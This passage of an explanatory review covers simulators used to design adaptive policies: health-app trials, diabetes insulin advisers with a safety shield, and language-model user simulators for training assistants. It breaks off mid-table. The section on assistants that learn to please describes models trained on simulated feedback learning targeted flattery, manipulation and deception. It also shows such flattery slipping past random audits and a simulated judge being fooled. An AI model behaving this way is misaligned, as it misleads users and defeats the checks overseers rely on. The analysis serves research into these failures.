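The FAA has had an equipment standard for ACAS Xa since February 2020. EUROCONTROL recommended in 2022 that Europe accept the system and monitor it in service, noting that faults had appeared in new TCAS equipment despite careful validation. Standards bodies issued a revised version in June 2023. TCAS is still the system airliners must carry.

A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased US pressure for change. Investigators found that limitations of the alerting systems on both aircraft had prevented an effective warning. The April 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* would set up a committee to recommend which aircraft should have to carry ACAS Xa. The committee would have to consider how long certification will take and whether all the necessary parts are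 commercially available, which suggests that airlines could not yet simply order the system. The bill would also require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa should issue advisories at lower altitudes, where it now suppresses them.

*US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 18 November 2026) reported an agreement in principle on a narrower requirement. Aircraft that already broadcast their position would also have to carry equipment to receive other aircraft's broadcasts. ACAS Xa can use these signals, but the agreement does not make ACAS Xa compulsory.

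## Digital health interventions trained on simulated patients and phone users

A health app can prompt the same person twice a day for months, so researchers can measure how each person responds and whether the response fades. The prompts are also mild enough to send or withhold at random. An airline pilot, by contrast, may go years without a collision warning, and nobody could send or withhold those warnings at random. Developers of health apps therefore have better data for a response model than designers of aircraft or school systems have, but they still have to assume some of the responses that matter most.

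An app of this kind is a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*. It uses information such as location, weather or heart rate to estimate when someone needs support or is ready to accept it, and a decision rule then determines what to send. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) explains how simulators help to design these rules.

### Randomising every prompt

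In a *micro-randomised trial*, the app randomises whether to send a prompt at each decision point, then records what the person does. Someone with two decision points a day for 12 weeks is randomised 168 times. The makers of HeartSteps, the walking app, ran a six-week trial of this kind with the app's first version and used the data to build their first simulator.

The chance of a prompt can vary from moment to moment, as long as the app records that chance. Suppose a person spends equal time in two situations, and a prompt always adds 60 steps in the next half hour.

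| Situation (invented example) | Chance of a prompt | Steps without a prompt | Steps with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting at a desk | 80% | 200 | 260 |
| Out and about | 20% | 800 | 860 |

Most prompts go out at the desk, so the average is 380 steps after a prompt and 680 without one. To correct for this, let $A_t$ be 1 if the app sent a prompt at decision $t$ and 0 if it did not, $p_t$ the chance that it would send one, and $Y_t$ the steps that followed. The estimated effect over $T$ decisions is

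$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{A_t Y_t}{p_t} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y_t}{1-p_t}\right]$$

An unlikely choice gets more weight because it represents all the similar moments when the app chose otherwise. In the example, the two terms average 560 and 500, which gives the correct effect of 60 steps. The same weights can be used for off-policy evaluation, which estimates from these records how a different policy would have performed.

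Ordinary usage logs rarely allow this calculation. If a fixed rule decides when the app sends a prompt, $p_t$ is always 1 or 0, and the formula divides by zero. Gazi and colleagues consider micro-randomised data ideal for a simulator because such data also show how the effect depends on circumstances, which the simulator has to reproduce for every action a policy might try.

McClurg and Wagner could use this design for the school robots. If a robot chose at random every 30 seconds whether to sound its siren, a five-minute session would contain ten small experiments. Smoke would be harder to study this way, because it lingers and would affect later decisions.

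As with the flood warnings, randomising whether each prompt is sent measures its effect only at the trial's usual prompting rate. A policy that sends far more prompts may cause a policy shift by making people tire of the app.

### Oralytics and the missing messages

The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth-brushing, had to build a simulator without any data on prompts. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes their plan for a trial in which about 70 people would use the app for ten weeks. The app would decide whether to send a message before each morning and evening brushing time, making 140 decisions per person. The reward was the number of seconds of brushing, measured by an electric toothbrush and capped at 180. Changing the algorithm during a registered clinical trial could invalidate the trial,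 so the team used simulations to choose one in advance.

Trella's team cites earlier work from 2021, in which Wang and colleagues used a simulator built from two datasets to test an algorithm for promoting running. For Oralytics, the team had only ROBAS 2, a study that recorded the brushing of 32 people for 28 days and sent them no messages.

The team first fitted one model to everybody, but the simulated users were too alike and varied too little from day to day. It then fitted a separate model to each person, choosing whichever of three types predicted that person's brushing times with the smallest error.

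| | Recorded | Simulated (version without a time trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing sessions missed | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Average length when people did brush (seconds) | 137.8 | 131.3 |
| Variance between users' averages | 1,416 | 1,699 |
| Average variance within a user | 1,161 | 1,406 |

These figures are fairly close, but a check on individual users gave a worse result. It compared how much each user's brushing times varied with the variation that user's model predicted. A perfect match would score 1, but the average score was 3.6 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3). Since the simulator's average variance within users was slightly too high, it probably made some users much too regular and others too erratic.

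The way the team chose between models may explain part of this. It minimised an error that depends only on the average brushing time a model predicts, not on the spread. For 14 of the 32 users it selected a Poisson model, in which the variance of the intended brushing time equals its mean. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds on average would then have a standard deviation of only about 11 seconds. An algorithm can learn about a simulated user this consistent faster than about a real one.

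The simulator also needed a response to messages, so the team *imputed* one, which means filling in missing data with plausible values. The team expected a message to matter no more than ordinary circumstances such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing. For each type of model, it set the effect to

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4} |w_{ij}|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of circumstance $j$ in the model of user $i$, and $N$ is the number of users. This is a sensible way to get the right order of magnitude, but taking absolute values turns noise into an effect. If none of the four circumstances had any influence, and the estimated weights missed zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula would still give an effect of 0.4.

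Trella and colleagues built four variants of the simulator, which differed in whether messages had the same effect on all users with the same type of model or a different effect on each user, and in whether brushing followed a trend over time. The team measured the trend over 28 days and stretched it over the ten weeks of the planned trial. If a user's sessions became 20 seconds shorter during ROBAS 2, they would therefore shorten by roughly 20 seconds over the whole simulated trial, although the same daily rate would shorten them by about 50 seconds.

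None of the variants made a message less effective when the user had recently received many others. The effect could change with the day of the study, but sending fewer messages would not prevent it from declining. These simulations therefore could not show whether an algorithm would tire people by sending too many messages.

### What the simulated trials could decide

The six candidate algorithms for Oralytics were all *contextual bandits*, which choose the action with the best expected immediate reward and ignore later consequences. Trella and colleagues knew that today's message might affect how someone responds to tomorrow's, but thought 140 noisy decisions too few to learn such delayed effects. The candidates differed in how they modelled brushing time and in how many users' data they pooled. Unlike the linear model, the "zero-inflated" model allows for the many missed sessions. Each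 figure below is the average number of seconds of brushing per session over 100 simulated trials with 72 users.

| Algorithm | No trend, effects differ | Trend, effects differ | No trend, same effect | Trend, same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, each user separately | 97.2 | 99.7 | 103.7 | 105.6 |
| Linear, groups of four | 99.8 | 102.3 | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| Linear, all users together | 101.3 | 104.0 | 109.0 | 111.2 |
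| Zero-inflated, each user separately | 100.0 | 102.6 | 107.2 | 109.4 |
| Zero-inflated, groups of four | 100.5 | 103.0 | 108.2 | 110.2 |
| Zero-inflated, all users together | 100.8 | 103.4 | 108.4 | 110.5 |

The linear algorithm that learned from all users together performed best in every variant. It beat the linear algorithm that learned from each user separately by 4.1 to 5.6 seconds, at least about five times the statistical error. Learning from everyone was better even when messages affected each user differently, because one person's data were too noisy to learn from alone. It also helped the users who brushed least.

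The choice between the linear and zero-inflated models is much less certain. When both learned from all users, they differed by 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and the error of that difference is about 0.8 seconds if the simulated trials were independent. The linear model did better in all four variants, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because all four are based on the same 32 people. The linear model also received the noise level of the ROBAS 2 data in advance, which could not be known so exactly in a real trial. The team's better reason for preferring the linear model was that it is simpler to compute and less likely to fail while running unattended.

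Oralytics has since run in a clinical trial, which Trella's team described in 2025. Because the algorithm chooses messages partly at random, such a trial provides data on the messages' effects, which ROBAS 2 lacked. The next simulator can therefore use measured effects instead of imputed ones.

### Redesigning an app between trials

Gazi and colleagues recommend a cycle in which a team uses the simulator to choose an algorithm, keeps the algorithm's design fixed during the deployment, updates the simulator with the new data, and then chooses again. Testing every design choice on real users would cost too much, and unplanned changes during a trial would make its results hard to interpret or repeat. They call the simulator a digital twin of a subpopulation because the people in the next trial are rarely the ones who supplied the data.

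The data from one trial seldom match the needs of the next. Between the first and second versions of HeartSteps, the original activity tracker went off the market, and the team added a measure of app use that the earlier data lacked. For the third version, the goal changed from more steps to a more positive attitude to exercise, which the team now believes matters more for lasting habits. The earlier trials did not measure that attitude, so the simulator has to infer it from how much people walked.

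For the second version, the simulator replayed recorded sequences of people's circumstances and generated only the response to each prompt. This works for circumstances the app can't change, such as the weather, but it would be a mistake for a person's patience with the app, which depends on how many prompts the policy has already sent.

Gazi and colleagues also note that only data from the next deployment can fully validate the simulator, and by then the team has made the decisions that the simulator was meant to inform. Until then, developers can check whether simulated behaviour makes sense to experts, whether it matches the behaviour of people left out of the fitting, and whether conclusions hold when they change doubtful assumptions.

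### Planning nine months from twelve weeks of data

The most detailed simulator in this line of work is for ADAPT, a trial planned to begin in autumn 2026 with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm that will decide whether to send an activity suggestion to about half of the patients. It will make 12 decisions a week for 36 weeks. Its reward is a weekly survey score for how pleasant the patient finds being active.

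Unlike the Oralytics simulator, this one includes fatigue. A suggestion can raise the next week's score by getting someone to walk and to look forward to exercise. It can also make the app seem less useful, which makes later suggestions less effective. This harm doesn't affect the score for at least another week, so an algorithm that uses only immediate results would miss it.

Liu and colleagues built 28 simulated patients, each from one participant in an earlier 12-week micro-randomised trial. For each participant, they fitted separate models of how useful the app seems and of background variables such as recent steps. They partly pooled data across participants to model the survey score, expected enjoyment and steps after a suggestion. Two participants had completed only one weekly check-in, and their separate models reproduce its ratings almost perfectly, as nearly any model would with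 a single observation.

The selection of participants probably makes the simulated patients too tolerant of the suggestions. The team started with 43 people who had completed the 12 weeks, so the simulator contains nobody who dropped out earlier. The team then excluded eight people with too little wristband or survey data, and seven whose scores were already so high that they were not typical of the intended patients. Gazi and colleagues advise against removing disengaged users, because the simulator then represents mainly people who stay engaged. People who stopped answering surveys may include those whom the suggestions annoyed most.

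The fatigue effect also depends partly on an assumption. Before fitting the model of steps, the team gave the average effect of recent suggestions a starting estimate of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, which amounts to being 95 per cent sure that frequent suggestions reduce walking. The direction is plausible, but data from 28 people could do little to correct the assumed size.

The data also do not cover the most intensive policies. The earlier trial randomly sent each suggestion with a probability of 50 per cent, so the chance of getting all 12 from Monday to Saturday was 1 in 4,096, and the 28 participants' 336 weeks probably include no such week. The new algorithm can send each suggestion with a probability of up to 90 per cent. At that rate, someone who never switches the suggestions off would receive all 12 in 28 per cent of weeks.

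### Where the simulated patients agree less well

To test the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran it freely 100 times for each participant from week 2 to week 12, using the suggestions that person had received. They counted how many real measurements fell within the middle 95 per cent of simulated values.

| Measurement | Share inside the range |
|---|---|
| Weekly survey score | 92.7% |
| Steps in the four hours after a decision | 89.9% |
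| Expected enjoyment of exercise | 93.8% |
| App views, wristband wear and daily check-ins (average) | 97.7% |

Agreement was weakest for steps, where twice as many real values fell outside the range as should have. The simulator was also less reliable for sudden changes and extreme values than for each person's general level. The team used the same records for fitting and testing, so agreement with new patients would probably be lower.

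The highest figure is the least informative because it is for yes-or-no outcomes. If a simulated patient wears the wristband in 90 runs out of 100, the middle 95 per cent of results includes both "yes" and "no", so either real outcome counts as a match. Even a simulator that got the rate of wristband wear badly wrong could score close to 100 per cent.

Another check found that, for all 21 participants with enough survey scores, a score above the model's prediction tended to be followed by one below it. Short records alone produce some of this pattern, but it could also mean that the model overestimates how much of one week's feeling carries over to the next. A one-point improvement adds about 1.7 points to the running total of scores if 40 per cent carries over, but only 1.25 if 20 per cent does. The team copied the pattern into the simulator's random noise, which makes the simulated scores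 look more realistic but does not change how long the benefit of a suggestion lasts.

The carry-over matters more because the plan covers a period three times as long as the data. Liu and colleagues simulated all 28 patients for 36 weeks with no suggestions, with every suggestion, and with random ones. All 8,400 runs produced finite values. This checks for numerical failure, not realism, because the program keeps continuous measurements within the range seen in the data. Some values for two patients clustered at the edge of that range, which suggests that their models would have gone beyond it without the limit.

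The team then compared five versions of the learning algorithm in 200 simulated trials. In the simulator as fitted, the standard version did no better than sending suggestions at random. Only one version did better. It used the steps and other measurements after each suggestion to divide the credit for the weekly score among the 12 decisions. Its advantage was small, except in a variant of the simulator where the team had made suggestions more beneficial. Liu and colleagues reasonably chose this version for the trial, since it was never worse than the alternatives. But the simulations give little reason to expect that personal timing will help these patients much more than random timing.

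### Diabetes and limits outside the policy

Diabetes simulators are based on physiology. The best known, the UVA/Padova simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, uses equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials, but not human trials, of automated insulin control for type 1 diabetes.

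In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) extended this family of models to type 2 diabetes and added an adviser that recommends insulin doses and meals. Simulated patients may or may not accept its recommendations. The regulator's decision covered neither addition. Following advice is a behaviour, so even this simulator needs a model of how patients respond to advice.

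The study tested eight algorithms for *safe reinforcement learning*, which look for a policy that satisfies

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d$$

where $C_t$ is a cost for danger and $d$ is the most that the designer will accept. The limit applies to the average over the training patients. If the designer accepts five dangerous episodes per patient, a policy that causes none in nine patients and 50 in the tenth will pass.

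Policies that stayed within the limit during training often broke safety requirements when tested on new simulated patients. This happened across three age groups and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. The patients differed in ways the policies could not observe directly, such as how strongly they reacted to insulin.

Kwon and colleagues responded with a *shield*, a separate program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. The shield predicts future glucose levels using a model that adjusts to the patient's recent readings.

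| Current glucose (mg/dL) | Action of the shield |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Recommends sugar or other carbohydrates and blocks all insulin |
| 60 to 80 | Leaves the decision to the learned policy |
| 80 or above | Predicts the result of the likeliest doses and penalises those that look dangerous |

With the shield, the share of time patients spent in the healthy range rose by 13 to 14 per cent for two of the strongest algorithms, and glucose levels varied less. The shield needs no retraining, and its emergency rule works even if its predictions are wrong, which is an advantage over a limit that exists only inside the learned policy.

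The middle row of the table is a weak point. When glucose is between 60 and 80, the patient depends on the policy whose safety was in doubt, even though glucose below 70 is already too low. The designers switched off predictions in this range because small errors made the shield repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. The penalties make a dangerous dose less likely but don't rule it out. All the patients were simulated, so the results don't show how well the shield would predict a real person's glucose.

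Phone apps have limits outside the learned policy as well, but mostly for a different purpose. Oralytics had to send each message with a probability between 35 and 75 per cent, so that researchers could still estimate the effect of messages after the trial. The upper limit also protects users from constant messages. The lower limit is bad for anyone who finds the messages annoying, because the app would still send about five a week after learning that they don't help that person. ADAPT has a lower minimum of 10 per cent, or about one suggestion a week, and lets patients turn suggestions off for a while, which protects them even if the simulator was wrong about fatigue.

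## Language-model users and the assistants trained on them

In this field, an assistant is a language model trained to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Improving one by trial and error can take 100,000 conversations, so developers have a second language model play the user. Setting up this kind of simulator takes only a short written instruction. Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real people, and their findings seem to conflict on which kind of simulator is better.

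### The simulated user as the environment

In a conversation, each of the assistant's replies is an action, and the user's next message is part of the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's reply like the web page that appears after a click. When a language model writes the user's messages during training, that model is therefore the environment in which the assistant learns.

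Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give the simulated user a goal $z$, such as converting a website to a PDF. The assistant doesn't see the goal and has to work it out from the messages. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $o_t$ is everything written up to and including $u_t$, then

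$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $P$ is the simulator. The conversation ends when the simulated user stops or after five turns. Two other language models, the judges, then read the goal and the whole conversation and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Their average is the reward.

The assistant holds five conversations from each starting point, and the learning algorithm compares each conversation's score with the average of the five. If the scores are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the average is 6.4, so the algorithm makes the assistant's replies in the conversations that scored 7 and 8 more likely and its replies in the other three less likely. Each training step uses 320 conversations, and about 300 steps take three days on eight processors.

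The assistant learns to deal only with the behaviour that $P$ produces. A model told to act as a user tends to write clear, cooperative messages, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, leave out details and lose patience.

### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues built several simulators from one 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest, a role-playing model, received only a goal and an instruction to act as a human user. A second started from a real person's opening message, and a third had an assigned personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, the team fine-tuned the model on the user messages from about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots in WildChat, a public collection. The team then used each simulator to train a separate copy of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, with the same judges and learning algorithm.

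In the user study, Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each of 283 people one of three writing tasks, such as a blog post. Participants chose a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants, picked the better reply and continued from it. In the table, "untrained" means the assistant before this training, and a tie counts as half a win.

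| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing model vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator vs trained on role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The last row is the best evidence that the choice of simulator matters, because it compares the two trained assistants directly. The data in the first row would also fit a true win rate of nearly 55 per cent, so practice with a role-playing model may still be useful.

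People tested only the assistant trained on the simplest role-playing model, but Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench. This benchmark has 1,024 real conversations, which were kept out of the training data. Each conversation has a checklist of things a good reply should do, and three new judge models marked which items each reply satisfied.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied |
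|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model with real opening messages | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with personalities | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% |

Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator also began with real opening messages. On WildBench, giving the simplest role-playing model real opening messages closed 3.0 points of its 7.9-point gap with the fine-tuned simulator. Realistic openings, which need no fine-tuning, may therefore account for part of the 57.3 per cent win rate in the user study.

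The user study also covered only writing, where the choice of simulator matters most. On WildBench, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more items in creative writing than the one trained on the simplest role-playing model, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Practice with realistic users seems to improve how an assistant works with someone, but not how well it solves problems.

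### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Using a more capable model to play the user did not reliably help. When Suh and colleagues tested role-playing with personalities, switching to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters changed the share of satisfied items from 57.7 per cent to 57.5 and 59.2 per cent, differences that could be due to chance. With fine-tuned simulators, the share rose from 60.7 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 61.5 per cent at 14 billion and 64.8 per cent at 32 billion. This is probably because a larger model learns more about how people write from the same conversations, whereas a role-playing model only becomes more fluent.

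*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a small experiment that trained one customer-service assistant with a 20-billion-parameter role-playing simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. Halfway through training, each assistant outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, so neither simulator was better for training in general.

Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with simulators it had not been trained with. The scores below are the judges' average rewards, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The final row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations, mostly with newer chatbots.

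| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained on role-playing model | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-playing model acts as the user. The difference of almost ten points appears only with the other simulators. A developer who tests an assistant with the simulator used to train it would miss this difference, although the people in the user study noticed it.

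These results come from small assistants, which may have more to learn from difficult users than a leading model would. The conversations were all in English, and the reward came from language models. Suh and colleagues trained each combination of simulator and starting assistant only once, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

Fine-tuned simulators are also vulnerable to policy shift. As the assistant learns, its replies become less like those in the recorded conversations, and the simulated user's reactions become less reliable. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. But an assistant trained this way might not learn to ask clarifying questions, because the benefit may come several turns later.

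### How closely simulated customers resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, evaluated the simulators rather than the assistants trained on them. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests to an airline or an online shop, follows company policy and updates a database. A language model normally plays the customer. The team recruited 451 people to play the customer, with three people on each of 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout.

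Their *User-Sim Index* (USI) summarises the comparison on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\bigr]$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how users give information, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

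$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29.0 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. Polite messages made up 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 47.6.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how much the assistant's success rate differs between simulated and real customers. It is the average difference across five levels of task difficulty, with more weight given to levels with more tasks. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give the assistant afterwards.

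| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction to errors | ECE | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (one group compared with another) | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest USI) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned on WildChat) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

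The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once and politely try something else when the assistant made a mistake. Real customers more often gave only part of the information at first and complained when things went wrong. The assistant succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent.

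Zhou and colleagues found it difficult to make a simulator more human-like through instructions. They wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but others moved further away, so the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human results also have weaknesses. The participants played customers from written instructions, with no money or travel plans of their own at stake. τ-bench also measures success by checking the database, but people considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. The inflated success rates are therefore good evidence that simulators make the test easier, but they do not precisely measure how much worse the assistants would serve real customers.

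The index also compares only averages, so a simulator can score well without resembling any individual customer, as with the simulated town in which everyone obeys every second heat alert. An assistant trained on such a simulator might never encounter customers as angry as the angriest real ones.

### Why fine-tuned simulators scored badly

Suh and colleagues largely followed UserLM-8B's training recipe, and their fine-tuned simulator worked very well. Yet UserLM-8B itself scored well below most general-purpose models on the index, as did two of the other three specialised simulators listed with it. The two studies gave their simulators different tasks, which probably explains much of the conflict between their results.

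A simulated customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions about orders, names and what to accept, whereas a simulated user in open-ended chat has a one-sentence goal and can pursue it in any plausible way. Models trained only to continue ordinary chats often follow such instructions badly, and UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with the specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with instructions rather than to any realistic difficulty they posed. Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason.

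Later results support this explanation. The Carnegie Mellon group behind the index built a new simulator, described in *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, adding a description of the speaker and their goal where the source had none. They then trained it on specific tasks, including playing a given character. On τ-bench, which was not part of its training, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 93.2 for reactions to errors, almost the same as people's 93.5.

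Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, compared this model with their own fine-tuned simulator, using a version of the index without the customer ratings. The two scored 80.4 and 80.2, above GPT-5.5 (76.7) but below people (91.8). Fine-tuning on human data can therefore produce a high score if the simulator also learns to play an assigned role.

*MIMESIS* gives a GPT-5.5 assistant's success rate as 63.6 per cent with real customers and 82 to 84 per cent when leading models play the customers. But Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the difference may come from a better assistant rather than from easier customers.

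### Whether resemblance predicts usefulness

Neither of the two main studies can show whether simulators with higher index scores produce better assistants, because Suh and colleagues did not calculate the index for their simulators and Zhou and colleagues did not train assistants. *MIMESIS* does both, but for only two simulators. Its own simulator had the higher index score, and assistants trained on it averaged 29.5 points across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for those trained on GPT-5.5. They also did better with each of nine unfamiliar users, though all nine were language models.

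Simulated users also have to resemble people in the features that matter for the task. GPT-4o wrote very differently from people, yet its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. Long, polite messages may do little harm when the aim is to estimate a success rate, but they could do more in training, because the assistant would get little practice with short or vague requests.

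Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether measures of simulator quality detect serious faults. They used real sessions in which people and assistants built things such as web apps and games. They damaged a simulator in ten ways, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favour one assistant, and checked whether its scores fell.

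The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better than chance at telling normal conversations from damaged ones. For five of the faults, the team compared groups of normal and damaged conversations. The probability that the index scored the normal group higher was between 0.44 and 0.61, depending on the fault and how many conversations it affected, and guessing would give 0.5. However, the test used the index outside customer service and without its comparison of success rates, which might have detected more of the damage.

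Some faults can improve a simulator's scores. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages per session than people did, so cutting its conversations short made it look more realistic on several measures, even though the simulated users then left before the work was finished.

The same team used the reactions of six simulators to rank nine assistants, and compared each ranking with one based on the reactions of real users. The best simulator matched the real-user ranking on about 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants. The simulator whose overall behaviour was most like people's matched it on about 26. The difference of four pairs is small, and the same language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users. The MIMESIS simulator came last in this comparison, perhaps because it received only the assistants' messages and not the files they had made.

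In one example, a user asked for a complete package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One assistant delivered the image files, while another supplied only prompts for an image generator. The simulated user, which had not been damaged, called both results "perfect". Training an assistant on that reaction would give it no extra reward for making the images.

Automatic success measures have a similar weakness. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions. If a simulated customer gives away information it was supposed to hold back, the assistant gets credit for an easier task than intended.

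### Assistants that learn to please

An assistant rewarded for approval can also get more reward by influencing the user than by helping. Suh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned targeted manipulation and deception.

An invented example shows why training might favour this. Suppose every user rates honest advice 7. When the assistant praises a bad plan, nine users in ten notice and rate the response 5, but the tenth rates it 10. Honest advice therefore averages 7, and constant praise averages 5.5. An assistant that recognises the users who reward praise, and flatters only them, averages 7.3. Training would favour this assistant, and someone checking a random sample of its conversations would find honest advice in about 90 per cent of them.

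*Model exploitation* is part of the problem, since a simulated user may approve of things that a real one would not. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators which agree with an assistant's mistakes encourage it to seek approval instead of completing the task. Its remedy is to train the simulator to behave more like real users, but this can't solve the whole problem. If one real person in ten gives flattery top marks, a perfectly faithful simulator will do so at the same rate, and the assistant will still learn to flatter such people. To prevent this, the reward has to measure whether the advice was good for the user.

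Judging an assistant with different models from those used in training can help if they recognise bad advice. Suh and colleagues used different judge models for training and for WildBench, so an assistant that had only learned the training judges' preferences would be less likely to score well.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate judges from training to save computing. Before each message, the simulated user privately writes down its thoughts and rates the assistant from 1 to 5, and this rating serves as the reward. The resulting assistants matched those trained with external judges, using less than half the computing. However, the simulator learned from ratings that another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred from the conversations, rather than from ratings given by users. Because the simulated user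 is also the only judge, an assistant that learns to fool it would be rewarded, with no separate judge to correct the rating.

### People in distress

The case for simulated users is strongest where practice on real people would be most dangerous, such as conversations with someone considering suicide. The studies above cover everyday chat, customer service and work tasks. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, which need their own comparison of simulated users with real people. The faults they found could have worse consequences in those conversations.

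A simulated patient that reveals everything at once would make the assistant's job too easy. Suppose 100 simulated patients and 100 real patients all have suicidal thoughts, and 90 of the simulated patients but only 20 of the real ones mention them without being asked. An assistant that responds well when patients mention these thoughts but never asks about them would miss 10 simulated patients and 80 real ones. Because it would miss so few in the simulator, training there would give it little incentive to ask.

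Fine-tuning on ordinary chat records may not correct this, because the records leave out many relevant conversations. WildChat's publishers removed conversations that automatic filters had flagged as toxic. One of these filters, OpenAI's moderation tool, also flags content about self-harm. In the larger collection used to train the second fine-tuned simulator, this step removed 1.54 million of about 4.74 million conversations. Most of the removed conversations probably had nothing to do with a crisis, but the remaining training data will include few people who describe one openly.

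Researchers also could not simply repeat the user study of Suh and colleagues with people in crisis, because half of the replies on screen would come from an assistant that the researchers expected to be worse. Actors or clinicians could play the patients, but how much a frightened person chooses to reveal is one of the hardest things to act. With consent, researchers could use transcripts from existing crisis services to check how often, and after which questions, real callers disclose suicidal thoughts. A simulated patient that disclosed them much more readily would be unsuitable for training.

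## Testing the learned policy before and during use

Fidelity checks measure how closely simulated people resemble recorded ones, but a developer choosing between policies needs to know which one will work better with real people. A simulator can closely match the recordings and still rank the policies wrongly. In the following invented example, two simulators estimate how many people each of three robot policies would keep from becoming victims.

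| Policy (invented example) | Real value | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 8.5 |
| B | 8 | 13 | 9 |
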